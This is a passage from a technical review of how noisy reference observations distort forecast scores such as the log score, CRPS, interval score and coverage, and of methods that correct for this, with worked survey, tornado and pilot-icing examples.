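| 2.5 | 2.34 | 2.84 | 1.41 | 2.04 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 4.54 | 0.56 | 1.73 | 4.7 | 33.3 |

The forecaster who knows most comes last by a wide margin on both the log score and the interval score. The survey is often several points off, and each time these scores heavily penalise a forecaster who has ruled out everything more than two points from the centre. The CRPS still ranks the forecasters correctly, but the sharpest forecaster's lead over the next shrinks from 0.85 points to 0.32.

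The log score of a calibrated forecaster is log σ + ω²/(2σ²) plus a constant. As σ falls, this score falls until σ equals ω and then rises, so becoming better informed improves the score only until the forecast is as precise as the reference. The turning point is σ = 1.04ω for a 95% interval score and σ = 0.41ω for the CRPS. The mean squared distance between reference and forecast is σ² + ω², which keeps falling as σ falls.

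So if the reference is clearly more precise than every forecaster, independent noise narrows the gaps between calibrated forecasters but cannot change their order on any of these scores. For two forecasters of nearly equal skill, the gap in log score shrinks by a fraction r², or 4% at r = 0.2.

### Which losses keep the ranking

Economists ran into this problem when they compared forecasts of volatility. An investor may want a forecast of the variance of tomorrow's return on a share, but even afterwards can observe only a single return, not the variance. If returns average zero, the squared return is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the day's variance.

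Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, which appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2011, calls a loss robust if it ranks any two variance forecasts in the same order against the true variance as against any conditionally unbiased estimate of it. Of nine losses that researchers had used for volatility, only two pass. One is squared error and the other is known as QLIKE:

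QLIKE = log h + (estimated variance)/h,

where h is the forecast variance.

Absolute error shows how badly the other losses can misrank forecasters. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and for normal returns the median squared return is only 0.45 times the true variance. A forecaster who reported the true variance every day would therefore lose to one who reported this median. For other losses on Patton's list, the best forecast under the same assumptions ranges from 0.28 to 3 times the true variance. Researchers had adopted several of these losses to stop a few extreme days from deciding the comparison.

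A better reference removes most of the distortion. Analysts can estimate a day's variance by adding up the squared returns over m short intervals. In Patton's simplest model, the standard deviation of the estimate's error is √(2/m) times the true variance, which is 141% for a single daily return, 39% for 13 half-hour intervals, and 16% for 78 five-minute intervals. The best forecast under absolute error is 0.95 times the true variance with 13 intervals and 0.99 times with 78. So once the reference is fairly good, the distortion shrinks roughly with the square of the reference's error, as it did for coverage and scores in the previous section.

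Patton proves that a robust loss must be linear in the estimated variance, apart from a term that does not involve the forecast. QLIKE is the log score of a normal forecast with centre zero and variance h, doubled and without its constant. Patton's result explains why QLIKE is robust even though the log score failed in the example at the start of this section. The squared return averages to the variance that Patton's forecasters are predicting, whereas (Y − μ)² averages to (X − μ)² plus ω². A scorer who knows ω can subtract ω², as Ferro's corrected log score does.

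Noise in the reference does not change how a robust loss ranks forecasts, but two robust losses can still rank the same two imperfect forecasts differently.

### Only forecasts of an average pass

Patton took it for granted that forecasters were predicting a variance, which is an average of squared returns. Hoga and Dimitriadis drop that assumption and ask what kinds of forecast anyone can compare reliably against a noisy reference. Let L(y, f) be the loss from forecasting the single number f when the value is y. They call a loss *exactly robust* if

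E[L(Y, f₁) − L(Y, f₂)] = E[L(X, f₁) − L(X, f₂)]

for every pair of forecasts f₁ and f₂ and every conditionally unbiased reference Y. The averages are conditional on what was known at the time of the forecast. A loss is *ordering robust* if the two sides merely have the same sign, so that the better forecaster stays ahead but perhaps by a different amount.

Exact robustness looks like the stronger demand, and Hoga and Dimitriadis consider it the more useful one. A large lead that the noise reduced to almost nothing would satisfy ordering robustness but would be very hard to detect. Their Theorem 1 shows that the two properties in fact pick out the same losses. It covers losses that are strictly consistent, meaning that one feature of the distribution, such as its mean or its median, is the unique best forecast. Such a loss is robust in either sense if and only if it is a Bregman loss, which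 has the form

L(y, f) = G(y) − G(f) − G′(f)(y − f)

for some strictly convex function G, plus any term that depends on y alone. With G(y) = y², this is the squared error (y − f)². The best forecast under any Bregman loss is the mean, so the theorem implies that only forecasts of a mean allow a robust comparison.

It is easy to check that squared error passes. Expanding the squares gives

(Y − f₁)² − (Y − f₂)² = f₁² − f₂² − 2Y(f₁ − f₂).

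The Y² terms cancel from the difference between the two squared errors, leaving it linear in Y. Replacing Y with X changes the difference by 2(Y − X)(f₁ − f₂), which averages zero if the reference error averages zero for every value of the forecasts. The same is true of any Bregman loss, because G(y) cancels from the difference.

The converse is harder to prove, but the idea is simple. If noise never changes the ranking, the best forecast of X must also be the best forecast of every conditionally unbiased Y. These references can have distributions of almost any shape and need only share their mean with X, so the best forecast can depend only on the mean. It can't be the median, for example, because a skewed reference error can move the median without changing the mean.

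Noise still makes a comparison by squared error less certain. The term 2(Y − X)(f₁ − f₂) averages to zero but varies, so the scorer needs more forecasts to detect a given lead. Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that their test for differences in skill loses power as the reference becomes noisier. For two good forecasts and r = 0.2, the scorer needs at most about 4% more forecasts.

The expansion also shows that a correlation between the reference error and the gap between the two forecasts biases the comparison. Suppose one forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and are unrelated to the survey's error of half a point. Another forecaster's errors are 2% larger, but it uses the polling firm's old data and repeats some of the firm's mistakes. If its errors and the survey's, both measured as estimate minus truth, have a correlation above about 0.1, the worse forecaster wins on squared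 error. Such a reference is not conditionally unbiased, because someone who knew both forecasts could partly predict its error. By comparison, with r = 0.2 and independent noise, a forecaster who knows slightly less than a correct rival can win on the log score by widening the stated spread, but only if the forecaster's errors are less than 0.04% larger than the rival's. At this level of precision, shared errors seem a much more serious threat to a ranking than independent noise.

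### Prediction intervals have no robust comparison

The ends of a central 95% interval are forecasts of two quantiles, the values that the truth falls below with probabilities of 2.5% and 97.5%. The interval score is the sum of the usual losses for those two quantiles, multiplied by 2/α. Theorem 1 rules out the interval score because quantiles are not means.

Conditional unbiasedness is a condition about means. Hoga and Dimitriadis show in an appendix that a similar condition for quantiles, such as the reference having the same median as the truth, is not enough. For quantities with continuous distributions on a bounded range, if replacing X with Y leaves the expected difference in quantile loss unchanged for every pair of forecasts, then X and Y must have the same distribution. An independent reference error always widens the distribution, so it can never meet this condition. The mean is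 therefore easier to evaluate robustly than the median, which they find surprising because the median is usually more robust in estimation.

The same appendix shows that the CRPS is not exactly robust. If one forecaster states the distribution of X and the other states the distribution of Y, the first scores better against X and the second scores better against Y, in both cases by the integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions.

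The proof requires the difference to be unchanged for all pairs of forecasts, but a scorer usually has one particular pair. Hoga and Dimitriadis add that, for a given pair, it is enough for the true value and the noisy reference to have the same distribution over the range between the two forecasts. Errors that only move readings around far in the tails therefore do not affect a comparison of two median forecasts. Poor forecasts tend to lie further apart than good ones, so they require the distributions to match over a wider range.

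For the interval score, this leads to a formula for the damage. Suppose two forecasters agree on the lower end but place the upper end at u₁ and u₂, with u₁ below u₂. Scoring against Y instead of X shifts the expected difference between their scores, in favour of the one with the wider interval, by

(2/α) × ∫ (F_X(u) − F_Y(u)) du, from u₁ to u₂,

where F_X(u) and F_Y(u) are the probabilities that the truth and the reading are at most u. In the survey example, the correct upper end is 44.9%. The truth falls below it 97.5% of the time and the reading 97.3% of the time. If a rival puts the upper end at 45.4%, the correct forecaster leads by 0.10 points of interval score against the truth and by 0.06 against the survey, on a total of nearly 12. The noise takes away a good part of the lead, but the lead was under 1% of the score to begin with.

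Hoga and Dimitriadis work out a similar case for absolute error, the loss for the median. They set up two forecasts with the same expected absolute error against the truth, one with a constant bias and the other with random noise. When the variance of the reference error is half that of the target, the expected absolute errors against the reference are both about 1.2 and differ by 0.0050. In the same set-up with a reference error one fifth as large as the unpredictable part of the truth, they differ by 0.0006.

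These effects are small, and the theorem does not quantify them. It shows only that no loss for quantiles preserves the ranking for every pair of forecasts and every unbiased reference, including very noisy references and forecasts that are almost tied. Hoga and Dimitriadis advise "extreme caution" about published comparisons that used absolute error for inflation, GDP growth and volatility. Their advice seems right when the reference is about as uncertain as the forecasts, as a squared daily return certainly is. If the reference is several times more precise than the forecasts, the advice seems too strong unless the forecasters are very close.

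Scoring more forecasts shrinks the sampling error but not the distortion, so a scorer with enough forecasts will find a "significant" difference that the noise created. Hoga and Dimitriadis cite Li and Patton's result on volatility that a test remains valid if the distortion shrinks faster than the sampling error, which is proportional to 1/√n for n forecasts. Analysts of share prices can meet this condition by using shorter intervals within the day, but a statistical office cannot do the same for GDP.

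For the overconfident forecaster, who stated 2.05 points, and the underconfident one, who stated 3.25, the distortion is 0.018 in log score and would reach two standard errors after about 5,400 forecasts. With 200 forecasts, chance affects the comparison far more than the survey's error does.

### Gross errors in the reference

The discussion so far concerns references with normally distributed noise. Kleen shows theoretically that gross errors, such as the data-entry errors in the previous section's example, affect rankings by the CRPS less than rankings by the log score.

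The reason lies in how the difference between two forecasters' scores behaves when y is far from both forecasts. For two normal forecasts with the same centre and stated spreads s₁ and s₂, the log scores differ by log(s₁/s₂) plus

((y − μ)²/2) × (1/s₁² − 1/s₂²),

which grows without limit as y moves away. The CRPS of each forecast also grows, but both grow at the same rate, by one point for each point that y moves. Their difference settles at (s₂ − s₁)/√π, however wrong the reading is.

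Suppose two forecasts have the same centre, and the truth scatters around it with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. One forecast correctly gives the standard deviation as 2.5, and the other is too wide at 5. On good readings, the correct forecast leads by an average of 0.32 in log score and 0.23 points in CRPS. A reading with a 20-point data-entry error instead favours the wide forecast by about 23.7 in log score and 1.41 points in CRPS. The wide forecast therefore wins on the log score if more than about one reading in 75 has such an error, but on the CRPS only if more than about one in seven does.

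Squared error is the standard robust loss, but it does not always protect the ranking from such errors. If the 20-point errors are equally often positive and negative, they cancel on average, and by Patton's theorem the expected ranking does not change. In a short record they may not cancel, and a single error can outweigh the rest. With two forecasts one point apart, a 20-point error shifts the difference in squared error by 40, while the difference in absolute error can never exceed one point. A scorer with 50 readings and one misplaced decimal point would therefore do better to use the CRPS, or to find and correct the mistake.

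## Ways to correct a score for reference error

If the size of the reference error is known, a scorer can correct for it by changing the forecast, the reference value or the scoring formula. Adding the reference error to the forecast restores the correct coverage, but the score then evaluates a forecast of the noisy reading instead of the true value. Subtracting the reference error's variance from the forecast's squared error gives, on average, the squared error against the true value, provided the reference error is independent of the forecast. Averaging over the possible true values can be worse than making no correction when the forecasts are skilful. If the reference error is normally distributed, there is no exact correction for coverage or the interval score, but a simple approximation works well.

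As before, formulas and numbers without a named source are original calculations that assume normal distributions and an independent reference error.

### Adding the error to the forecast

To perturb a normal forecast, the scorer replaces the stated spread σ with √(σ² + ω²) and keeps the centre unchanged. Weather services often issue an ensemble, a set of model runs that together represent the forecast. To perturb an ensemble, the scorer adds an independent random error to each run. If the forecaster gives only a 95% interval of half-width h and a normal shape seems reasonable, the new half-width is √(h² + (1.96ω)²). In the survey example, the wider interval brings coverage against the survey back to 95.0%.

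Bach and colleagues prove that perturbing the forecast makes any proper score proper with respect to the noise, because the perturbed version of a correct forecast is the correct forecast of the reading. Perturbing also corrects the ranking in the previous section's example, where an overconfident forecaster who stated 2.05 points lost to an underconfident one who stated 3.25. After perturbing, the overconfident forecaster leads by 0.014 in log score, close to the lead of 0.013 when both are scored against the true value.

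Perturbing hardly changes the level of the score. For a correct forecast, the log score against the reference exceeds the score against the truth by r²/2 before perturbing and by ½ log(1 + r²) after. At r = 0.2, the differences are 0.0200 and 0.0196. Scores from years with different surveys therefore still can't be compared. For example, if the polling firm cuts its sample from 10,000 people to 1,000, the perturbed log score worsens from 2.35 to 2.50 even though the forecaster hasn't changed.

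Perturbing the forecast also hides some of the forecaster's mistakes. Stating a spread of 2.05 points when the correct spread is 2.5 worsens the log score against the truth by 0.045. After perturbing, the penalty is 0.041 with a survey of 10,000 people and only 0.009 with a survey of 400, because the smaller survey's error accounts for most of the perturbed spread. The reduction differs between forecasters, so two imperfect forecasters who are nearly tied can still swap ranks.

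Candille and Talagrand (2008) describe the same trade-off for ensembles in *Impact of observational error on the validation of ensemble prediction systems*. They separate reliability, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from resolution, how far different forecasts go with different outcomes. Compared with a system's performance against the truth, perturbing the forecasts leaves reliability unchanged and makes resolution worse, as expected, because the added noise makes the forecasts more alike.

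Overestimating ω is the main practical danger. A scorer who believes the survey's error is 1.5 points when it is really 0.5 would judge the forecaster who stated 2.05 to be almost perfectly calibrated.

### Treating the reading as a distribution

Candille and Talagrand also propose leaving the forecast alone and replacing the reading with a probability distribution that represents its error. A survey result of 45.0% with a standard error of half a point would then count as a 50% chance that the true share is above 45%. Most of the usual scores still work, because they can compare a forecast with a probability as well as with a yes or no. The exception is the rank histogram, which counts how often the outcome falls in each position among the ensemble's members.

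The distribution counts the reference error twice, even though it seems to describe accurately what the scorer knows. The reading already differs from the true value by the reference error, and drawing a value from the distribution adds a second error of the same typical size. The average squared distance from the forecast's centre to a drawn value is σ² + 2ω², so the average log score rises by r² instead of r²/2.

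For the CRPS, the natural version replaces the step at the reading with a normal cumulative curve of standard deviation ω. The expected score of a calibrated forecast becomes

(σ/√π)(2√(1 + r²) − 1 − r).

At r = 0.2, the corrected score is 16% below the score against the truth, so every forecaster appears to have improved. The drop comes from the term −r, which subtracts ω/√π points from every forecaster's score and so doesn't affect the ranking. The remaining terms add up to 4% more than the score against the truth, twice the increase without any correction.

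In Candille and Talagrand's simulations, this method gave worse reliability than scoring against the truth. It gave better resolution when the observation error was below a certain size, but this hardly counts in the method's favour, since the aim is to recover the score against the truth.

### Subtracting the error from the score

Ferro changes the scoring formula. An error-corrected score s(f, y) must satisfy

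E[s(f, Y) | X = x] = s₀(f, x)

for every forecast f and every possible truth x, where s₀ is the ordinary score. On any one occasion the corrected score may be too high or too low, but its average over the possible readings equals the score that the truth would have given.

The reference error adds ω² to the average squared error, so the scorer subtracts ω². The corrected log score of a normal forecast is

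log σ + ((y − μ)² − ω²)/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π.

The scorer needs to know the standard deviation of the reference error, ω, but not how the truth varies. The error doesn't have to be normally distributed, as long as it has mean zero and variance ω². Ferro also proposes corrected versions of the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits non-normal forecasts because it uses only their mean and variance. When the quality of the reference changes, the scorer keeps the scores comparable by subtracting the ω² that applies on each occasion.

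For the survey result of 45.0%, the correction lowers the log score only from 3.84 to 3.82, while the score against the true share of 44.5% is 3.46. The correction therefore does little for a single forecast, but over many forecasts it removes the whole bias. It also undoes the reversal described at the start of the previous section. At r = 0.5, the correct forecaster again scores 0.500, and the forecaster who stated too wide a spread scores 0.512.

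Subtracting a constant does not make the readings less noisy. The noise matters most for sharp forecasts, because the formula divides it by σ². The three calibrated forecasters from the earlier sections, scored here against the survey of 384 people (ω = 2.5), show how quickly its effect grows as σ shrinks.

| σ, in points | Expected log score against Y | Expected log score after correction | Standard deviation of one corrected score | Forecasts needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
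|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.15 | 3.03 | 0.88 | 78 |
| 2.5 | 2.84 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 200 |
| 1 | 4.54 | 1.42 | 5.13 | 2,628 |

The correction restores the right ranking of the forecasters, but the scorer needs about 2,600 forecasts to measure the sharpest forecaster's score as precisely as 50 forecasts would if the true values were known.

The corrected score is practically useless for even sharper forecasts. With the better survey, for which ω = 0.5, a calibrated forecaster with σ = 0.1 has an expected corrected score of −0.88, but individual scores have a standard deviation of 18. Whenever a reading is within ω of the forecast's centre, the corrected squared error is negative, and dividing it by a very small σ² produces a large reward.

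A short record can have the same problem. If the average of (Y − μ)² is less than ω², the corrected score improves without limit as the stated spread shrinks towards zero, so anyone who tuned the spread to that record would claim certainty. With ten forecasts, the average falls below ω² just over half the time for the forecaster with σ = 0.1, and about two times in a million for the one with σ = 2.5.

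### Inverting the error rates of a yes/no reference

When the outcome is a yes or a no, the reference error consists of two misclassification rates. Let e₀ be the chance that the reference wrongly gives a yes when the truth is no, and e₁ the chance that it wrongly gives a no when the truth is yes. A corrected score needs one value for each possible reading, and Ferro's condition supplies two equations:

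(1 − e₀) s(f, 0) + e₀ s(f, 1) = s₀(f, 0)

e₁ s(f, 0) + (1 − e₁) s(f, 1) = s₀(f, 1).

Their solution is

s(f, 1) = [(1 − e₀) s₀(f, 1) − e₁ s₀(f, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

s(f, 0) = [(1 − e₁) s₀(f, 0) − e₀ s₀(f, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

Suppose spotters miss 20% of tornadoes and report one on 5% of the days without any. A forecaster gives a 5% chance of a tornado on many days, and tornadoes occur on 5% of them. The spotters report a tornado on 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75% of these days, and more than half of their reports are false.

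The usual score for yes/no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Here it is 0.9025 after a yes and 0.0025 after a no. The corrected values are

s(f, 1) = (0.95 × 0.9025 − 0.20 × 0.0025)/0.75 = 1.1425

s(f, 0) = (0.80 × 0.0025 − 0.05 × 0.9025)/0.75 = −0.0575.

Both scores lie outside the usual range of 0 to 1, but they average to the correct score. On a day with a tornado, the expected score is 0.80 × 1.1425 + 0.20 × (−0.0575) = 0.9025.

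Without the correction, a rival who always forecasts 8.75% scores 0.0798 and beats the correct forecaster, who scores 0.0813. With the correction, the correct forecaster wins, scoring 0.0475 against the rival's 0.0489.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give the same solution for any strictly proper score, using an idea from machine learning for training classifiers on examples with some wrong labels. They also show how to estimate the error rates without knowing the truth, using several reports on each case. If three spotters watched the same area, each would report a tornado on 8.75% of days, any two would both report one on 3.4%, and all three would report one on 2.6%. Given that tornadoes occur on fewer than half of days, only one combination of e₀, e₁ and tornado frequency produces these three figures. The method assumes that the spotters'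 errors are independent given whether a tornado occurred. If the same dark cloud misleads all three, the method will underestimate their error rates.

The divisor 1 − e₀ − e₁ measures how informative the reference is about the truth. It equals 1 for a perfect reference and 0 for one unrelated to the truth. Liu and Chen show that the variance of the corrected score grows without limit as the divisor approaches 0.

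Pilot reports of ice on aircraft come close to that limit. In *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert matched 74 pilot reports with measurements from specially equipped research aircraft. The research aircraft found ice in 43 of the 53 cases where pilots had reported it and in 17 of the 21 where they had not. Both rates are 81%, so in this sample the pilots' reports gave almost no information about whether there was ice. In Ferro's notation, e₀ = 10/14 and e₁ = 17/60, and the divisor is 0.0024. Inverting these error rates to correct scores would multiply the differences between them by about 420.

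Briggs and colleagues use the probabilities that ice is present after a "yes" observation and after a "no" observation. Their skill score assumes that the first probability is clearly higher, so they tried 0% and 10% for the second instead of the measured 81%. Skill fell from 0.342 to 0.227. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* allows these probabilities to come from expert opinion where no better measurements exist.

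These chances depend on how common the event is, whereas e₀ and e₁ may stay the same from place to place. Ice was present in 60 of the 74 matched cases, presumably because research aircraft look for it. The chance of ice after a report would probably be lower for ordinary flights, even if pilots reported just as accurately.

A yes/no event often comes from comparing a continuous quantity with a threshold, which makes the inversion inexact. If the question is whether support exceeds 45%, a survey with ω = 0.5 gives the wrong answer 34% of the time when true support is 44.8%, and almost never when it is 43%. Forecasters know something about how close the truth is to the threshold, so a single pair of error rates is too high for confident forecasts and too low for doubtful ones.

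Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, met this problem when they scored forecasts of extreme temperatures. They used a version of the correction from Ramon, Lledó and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in the observational reference*, in which e₀ and e₁ depend on the forecast. They sorted the forecast probabilities into ten equal bins and estimated the rates separately for each bin and month. The score is then unbiased again but no longer proper, because the forecaster's stated probability affects the correction. Wessel and colleagues treat the result as unreliable when the divisor is below 0.05.

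### Averaging over the possible truths

Bessac and Naveau reverse Ferro's condition. Ferro fixes the truth and averages over readings, whereas they fix the reading and average the ordinary score over the values that the truth might have had:

s(f, y) = E[s₀(f, X) | Y = y].

To calculate this, the scorer needs a prior, a distribution for the truth before seeing the reading. They assume that this is the climatology, the distribution of X over all occasions, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Put k = σ₀²/(σ₀² + ω²). Given a reading y, the truth then has mean

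ȳ = k y + (1 − k) μ₀

and variance kω². The mean lies between the reading and the long-run average, because an unusually high reading probably owes some of its height to error. The corrected log score is

log σ + [kω² + (ȳ − μ)²]/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π.

The CRPS also has a closed form. With v² = σ² + kω² and z = (ȳ − μ)/v, it is

v[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z)] − σ/√π.

The same idea works when the error multiplies the truth, as it often does in rainfall measurements. Bessac and Naveau model the truth with a gamma distribution and the error with an inverse gamma distribution, both of which allow only positive values. With one set of their parameters, average rainfall is 3.5 units and the error factor averages 1. The truth then averages 5.1 when the reading is 7.0. For models without convenient formulas, they suggest drawing random samples from the distribution of the truth given the reading.

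Naveau and Bessac prove that, for any given forecast, this method's score has the same mean as Ferro's and a variance that is no larger. By their formula, when the forecast is centred on the climatological mean, the variance of Ferro's corrected log score is ((σ₀² + ω²)/σ₀²)⁴ times that of this method's score. With σ₀² = 4, this ratio is 1.27 for ω² = 0.25, 2.44 for ω² = 1 and 9.4 for ω² = 3.

The proof compares the two scores for a fixed forecast while the truth and the reading vary. Real forecasts change from one occasion to the next, and good ones change with the truth. An original calculation shows that this matters a great deal. Suppose the truth has a climatological variance of 4 and ω² = 0.25. The forecaster's centre varies from day to day with a variance of 3, and the truth scatters around that centre with a variance of 1, so the correct mean squared error is 1.00.

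Without correction, the scorer finds 1.25, and Ferro's subtraction gives 1.00. For the conditional average, k is 0.941, and the result is

kω² + k²(1 + ω²) + (1 − k)² × 3 = 0.235 + 1.107 + 0.010 = 1.35.

So the correction has moved the estimate further from the truth. The prior describes what someone would believe about X after seeing only the reading. The forecast also carries information about X, and the average leaves it out. In general, the estimated mean squared error of a calibrated forecaster is too high by

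2ω²(σ₀² − σ²)/(σ₀² + ω²).

This bias is zero for someone who always forecasts the climatology, the case the proof covers. It exceeds ω², the bias of the uncorrected score, once σ² is below (σ₀² − ω²)/2, or roughly when the forecast explains more than half of the variation in the truth. The lower variance does little to offset the bias, and in this example Ferro's subtraction estimates the mean squared error better when there are six or more forecasts.

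The conditional average still ranks calibrated forecasters correctly by squared error as long as ω is smaller than σ₀, but it shrinks the gaps between their scores, by 12% in this example. It seems reasonable for scoring one fixed distribution, such as a climate model's overall distribution of wind speeds, but poor for scoring daily forecasts.

Using the forecaster's own distribution as the prior takes account of the forecast's information about X, but it makes the correction circular. A correct forecaster still gets the right mean squared error, 1.00. But a forecaster with the same centres and a stated spread of 0.5 instead of 1 would appear to have a mean squared error of 0.44, because the scorer attributes much of each miss to survey error. Leaving out the constant, that forecaster's log score would be 0.18, which is better than the correct forecaster's 0.50. Scored against the truth,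 it would be 1.31. The corrected score improves without limit as the stated spread shrinks.

A sound prior would have to come from another source, such as past cases in which a much better reference showed how far the truth usually was from the forecast. But a scorer with such a record already knows most of what the correction is meant to reveal. Duc and Saito (2018), in *Verification in the presence of observation errors: Bayesian point of view*, also treat the problem as inference about an unobserved truth, and any Bayesian method needs a source for its prior.

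### Why coverage has no exact correction

Ferro's condition has no solution for coverage if the reference error is normal. A corrected count would have to be a function g of the reading whose average over the error, for a given truth x, is 1 if x lies inside the interval and 0 if it lies outside. But for any g, the average of g(x + error) changes smoothly with x, because a small change in x only slightly changes the weights on g's values. The average therefore can't jump from 1 to 0 at the end of the interval.

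The interval score is continuous but has a kink at each end of the interval, where its slope changes by 40 for a 95% interval. Averaging over a normal error smooths out kinks as well as jumps, so the interval score has no exact correction. Neither does absolute error, which has a kink at the forecast, or the CRPS of an ensemble, which has one at each member. The yes/no case does have an exact correction because the truth has only two possible values, and the corrected score needs to be right only at those two.

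To correct a coverage score by treating "inside the interval" as a yes/no event and inverting its error rates, the scorer would need to know those rates. They depend on how often the true value falls just inside or just outside the ends of the interval, which is roughly what a coverage check is meant to find out.

The CRPS of a normal forecast is smooth, and it has an exact correction if σ is larger than ω. In the earlier formula, E|Z − y| − ½E|Z − Z′|, only the first term contains the reading. If the scorer draws Z in that term from a narrower distribution, with variance σ² − ω² instead of σ², the reference error adds ω² to the variance of Z − Y and brings it back to what it would be with the truth. Put τ = √(σ² − ω²) and z = (y − μ)/τ. The corrected score is

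τ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z)] − σ/√π.

The last term keeps the original σ because it doesn't depend on the reading. In the survey example, τ is 2.449 points and the expected score falls from 1.44 to the correct 1.41. This correction narrows the forecast, whereas perturbing widens it. When σ equals ω, the first term becomes the absolute error |y − μ|. When σ is less than ω, no function of the reading can correct the score. With the survey of 384 people, the scorer could correct the CRPS for the forecasters with σ = 5 and σ = 2.5, but not for the sharpest forecaster.

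### Approximate corrections for intervals

For smooth functions, there is a general recipe. *Quantile Regression of Latent Longitudinal Trajectory Features* (2018) uses a result of Stefanski and Cook for normal errors, which corrects a function g with the series

g(y) − (ω²/2) g″(y) + (ω⁴/8) g⁗(y) − …

where g″ and g⁗ are the second and fourth derivatives. For squared error, g″ is 2 and all later terms vanish, which gives Ferro's subtraction of ω². That paper first smooths the kinked loss function for quantiles and then keeps only the first two terms. *MECfda* (2025), a software package, also corrects a smoothed quantile loss. The paper deals with random errors in repeated measurements of each subject's outcome, and the package with errors in the predictors of a regression, but the algebra carries over.

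A scorer of intervals can apply the first two terms to the average over many forecasts, which is smooth even though each single score is not. Let p be the density of the readings, measured as distances from the forecast's centre, and p′ its slope. Then

coverage of the truth ≈ coverage against Y + (ω²/2)[p′(lower end) − p′(upper end)].

Readings usually thin out towards both ends of an interval, so the adjustment is positive. For calibrated forecasts it works well even with fairly noisy references:

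| r | Coverage against Y | After the adjustment | Coverage of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 94.0% | 95% |

These figures use the exact slopes. In practice the scorer has to estimate them from the readings near the ends, which is hard with a few hundred forecasts. Fitting a normal curve to all the readings gives steadier estimates, but it assumes that the readings follow that curve.

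The interval score is easier, because its adjustment uses the density itself:

interval score against the truth ≈ score against Y − (ω²/α)[p(lower end) + p(upper end)].

In the survey example, about 2.5% of readings fall within half a point of each end, so each density is about 0.025 per point. The adjustment is (0.25/0.05) × 0.049 = 0.25 points, which lowers the score from 11.93 to 11.68. The score against the true values is 11.69.

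A scorer who doubts that the error is normal or independent can calculate bounds instead. If the reading is never more than δ from the truth, a reading that lies at least δ inside the interval guarantees that the truth is inside too. Conversely, whenever the truth is inside, the reading must lie within the interval widened by δ at each end. So the scorer counts twice:

coverage of the shrunken intervals against Y ≤ coverage of the truth ≤ coverage of the widened intervals against Y.

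If a share η of the errors exceeds δ, the scorer subtracts η from the lower bound and adds it to the upper bound. The bounds hold even if the reference is biased or its errors also appear in the forecast. They also work well for instruments that round their readings, because rounding to the nearest degree gives δ = 0.5 exactly.

The bounds can be wide. With r = 0.2 and δ equal to three standard errors, a calibrated forecaster's coverage could be anywhere from 81.5% to 99.1%, a range too wide for almost any use. With r = 0.05, the range is 92.7% to 96.8%. The bounds are therefore useful mainly with very precise references, and the second-order adjustment is better whenever independence is credible.

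### Choosing between the methods

For normal forecasts with σ comfortably larger than ω, Ferro's subtraction seems the best choice for the log score, and the narrower first term for the CRPS. For coverage, widening the intervals is the simplest check, while the second-order adjustment estimates coverage of the true value. The third column below uses the example with a true mean squared error of 1.00.

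| Method | What the scorer must know | Mean squared error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 1.25 | Favours forecasts that are too wide |
| Perturb the forecast | Distribution of the error | 1.25, against a stated variance of 1.25 | Scores a forecast of the reading |
| Treat the reading as a distribution | Distribution of the error | 1.50 | Counts the error twice |
| Subtract ω², or invert the error rates | ω, or e₀ and e₁ | 1.00 | Very noisy for sharp forecasts or poor references |
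| Average over the truth given the reading | Distributions of the error and the truth | 1.35 | Leaves out what the forecast reveals |
| Second-order adjustment | ω and the density of readings near the interval's ends | 1.00 | Approximate for intervals, and worse as r nears 1 |
| Bounds from shrunken and widened intervals | Largest likely error | Does not apply | Wide unless r is very small |

All these corrections except the bounds assume that the reference error is independent of the forecast. If the reference and the forecast share error, the corrections can move the score further from its true value. In the earlier example with r = 0.2 and a correlation of −0.5, the survey and the forecaster tended to err in the same direction, and the mean squared error was 6.25 against the truth and 5.25 against the survey. Subtracting ω² lowers the survey-based score to 5.00, which is further from 6.25.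 The scorer should instead subtract ω² + 2c, where c is the covariance of the two errors, which here means adding 1.00. When the forecaster's sample is part of the reference's, c is −ω², so the scorer should add ω².

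## Experiments in which the truth is known

In a simulation, the experimenter generates the truth and can score the same forecasts against both the truth and a reference made by adding error to it. Any systematic difference between the two sets of scores comes from the reference error. The experiments agree with the formulas above that noise in the reference makes good forecasts look overconfident, and that adding matching noise to the forecasts removes the effect. An interval whose width is set from noisy references usually contains the truth more often than stated, but it can contain it less often if the reference error pulls readings towards the forecast or always has the same sign.

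As before, numbers without a named source are original calculations.

### Rank histograms and the Lorenz experiments

Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, used a small model of a chaotic system that Lorenz published in 1963. It has three variables:

du/dt = 10(v − u)

dv/dt = 28u − v − uw

dw/dt = uv − (8/3)w.

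Two nearly identical starting points soon lead to quite different states, much as in the atmosphere.

Each forecast began with a typical state of the model, picked at random as the truth. Adding normal noise to this state gave the analysis, which stands for a weather service's estimate of present conditions. Adding further noise to the analysis gave 50 more starting points. The model then ran forward 2,000 time steps from all 52 states. The runs from the analysis and the 50 other points formed a 51-member ensemble, the same size as ECMWF's at the time. The forecast quantity was the final state's distance from the origin, divided by its long-run average. The reference was the true value of this quantity, either exact or with added normal noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, which is 2% of the average.

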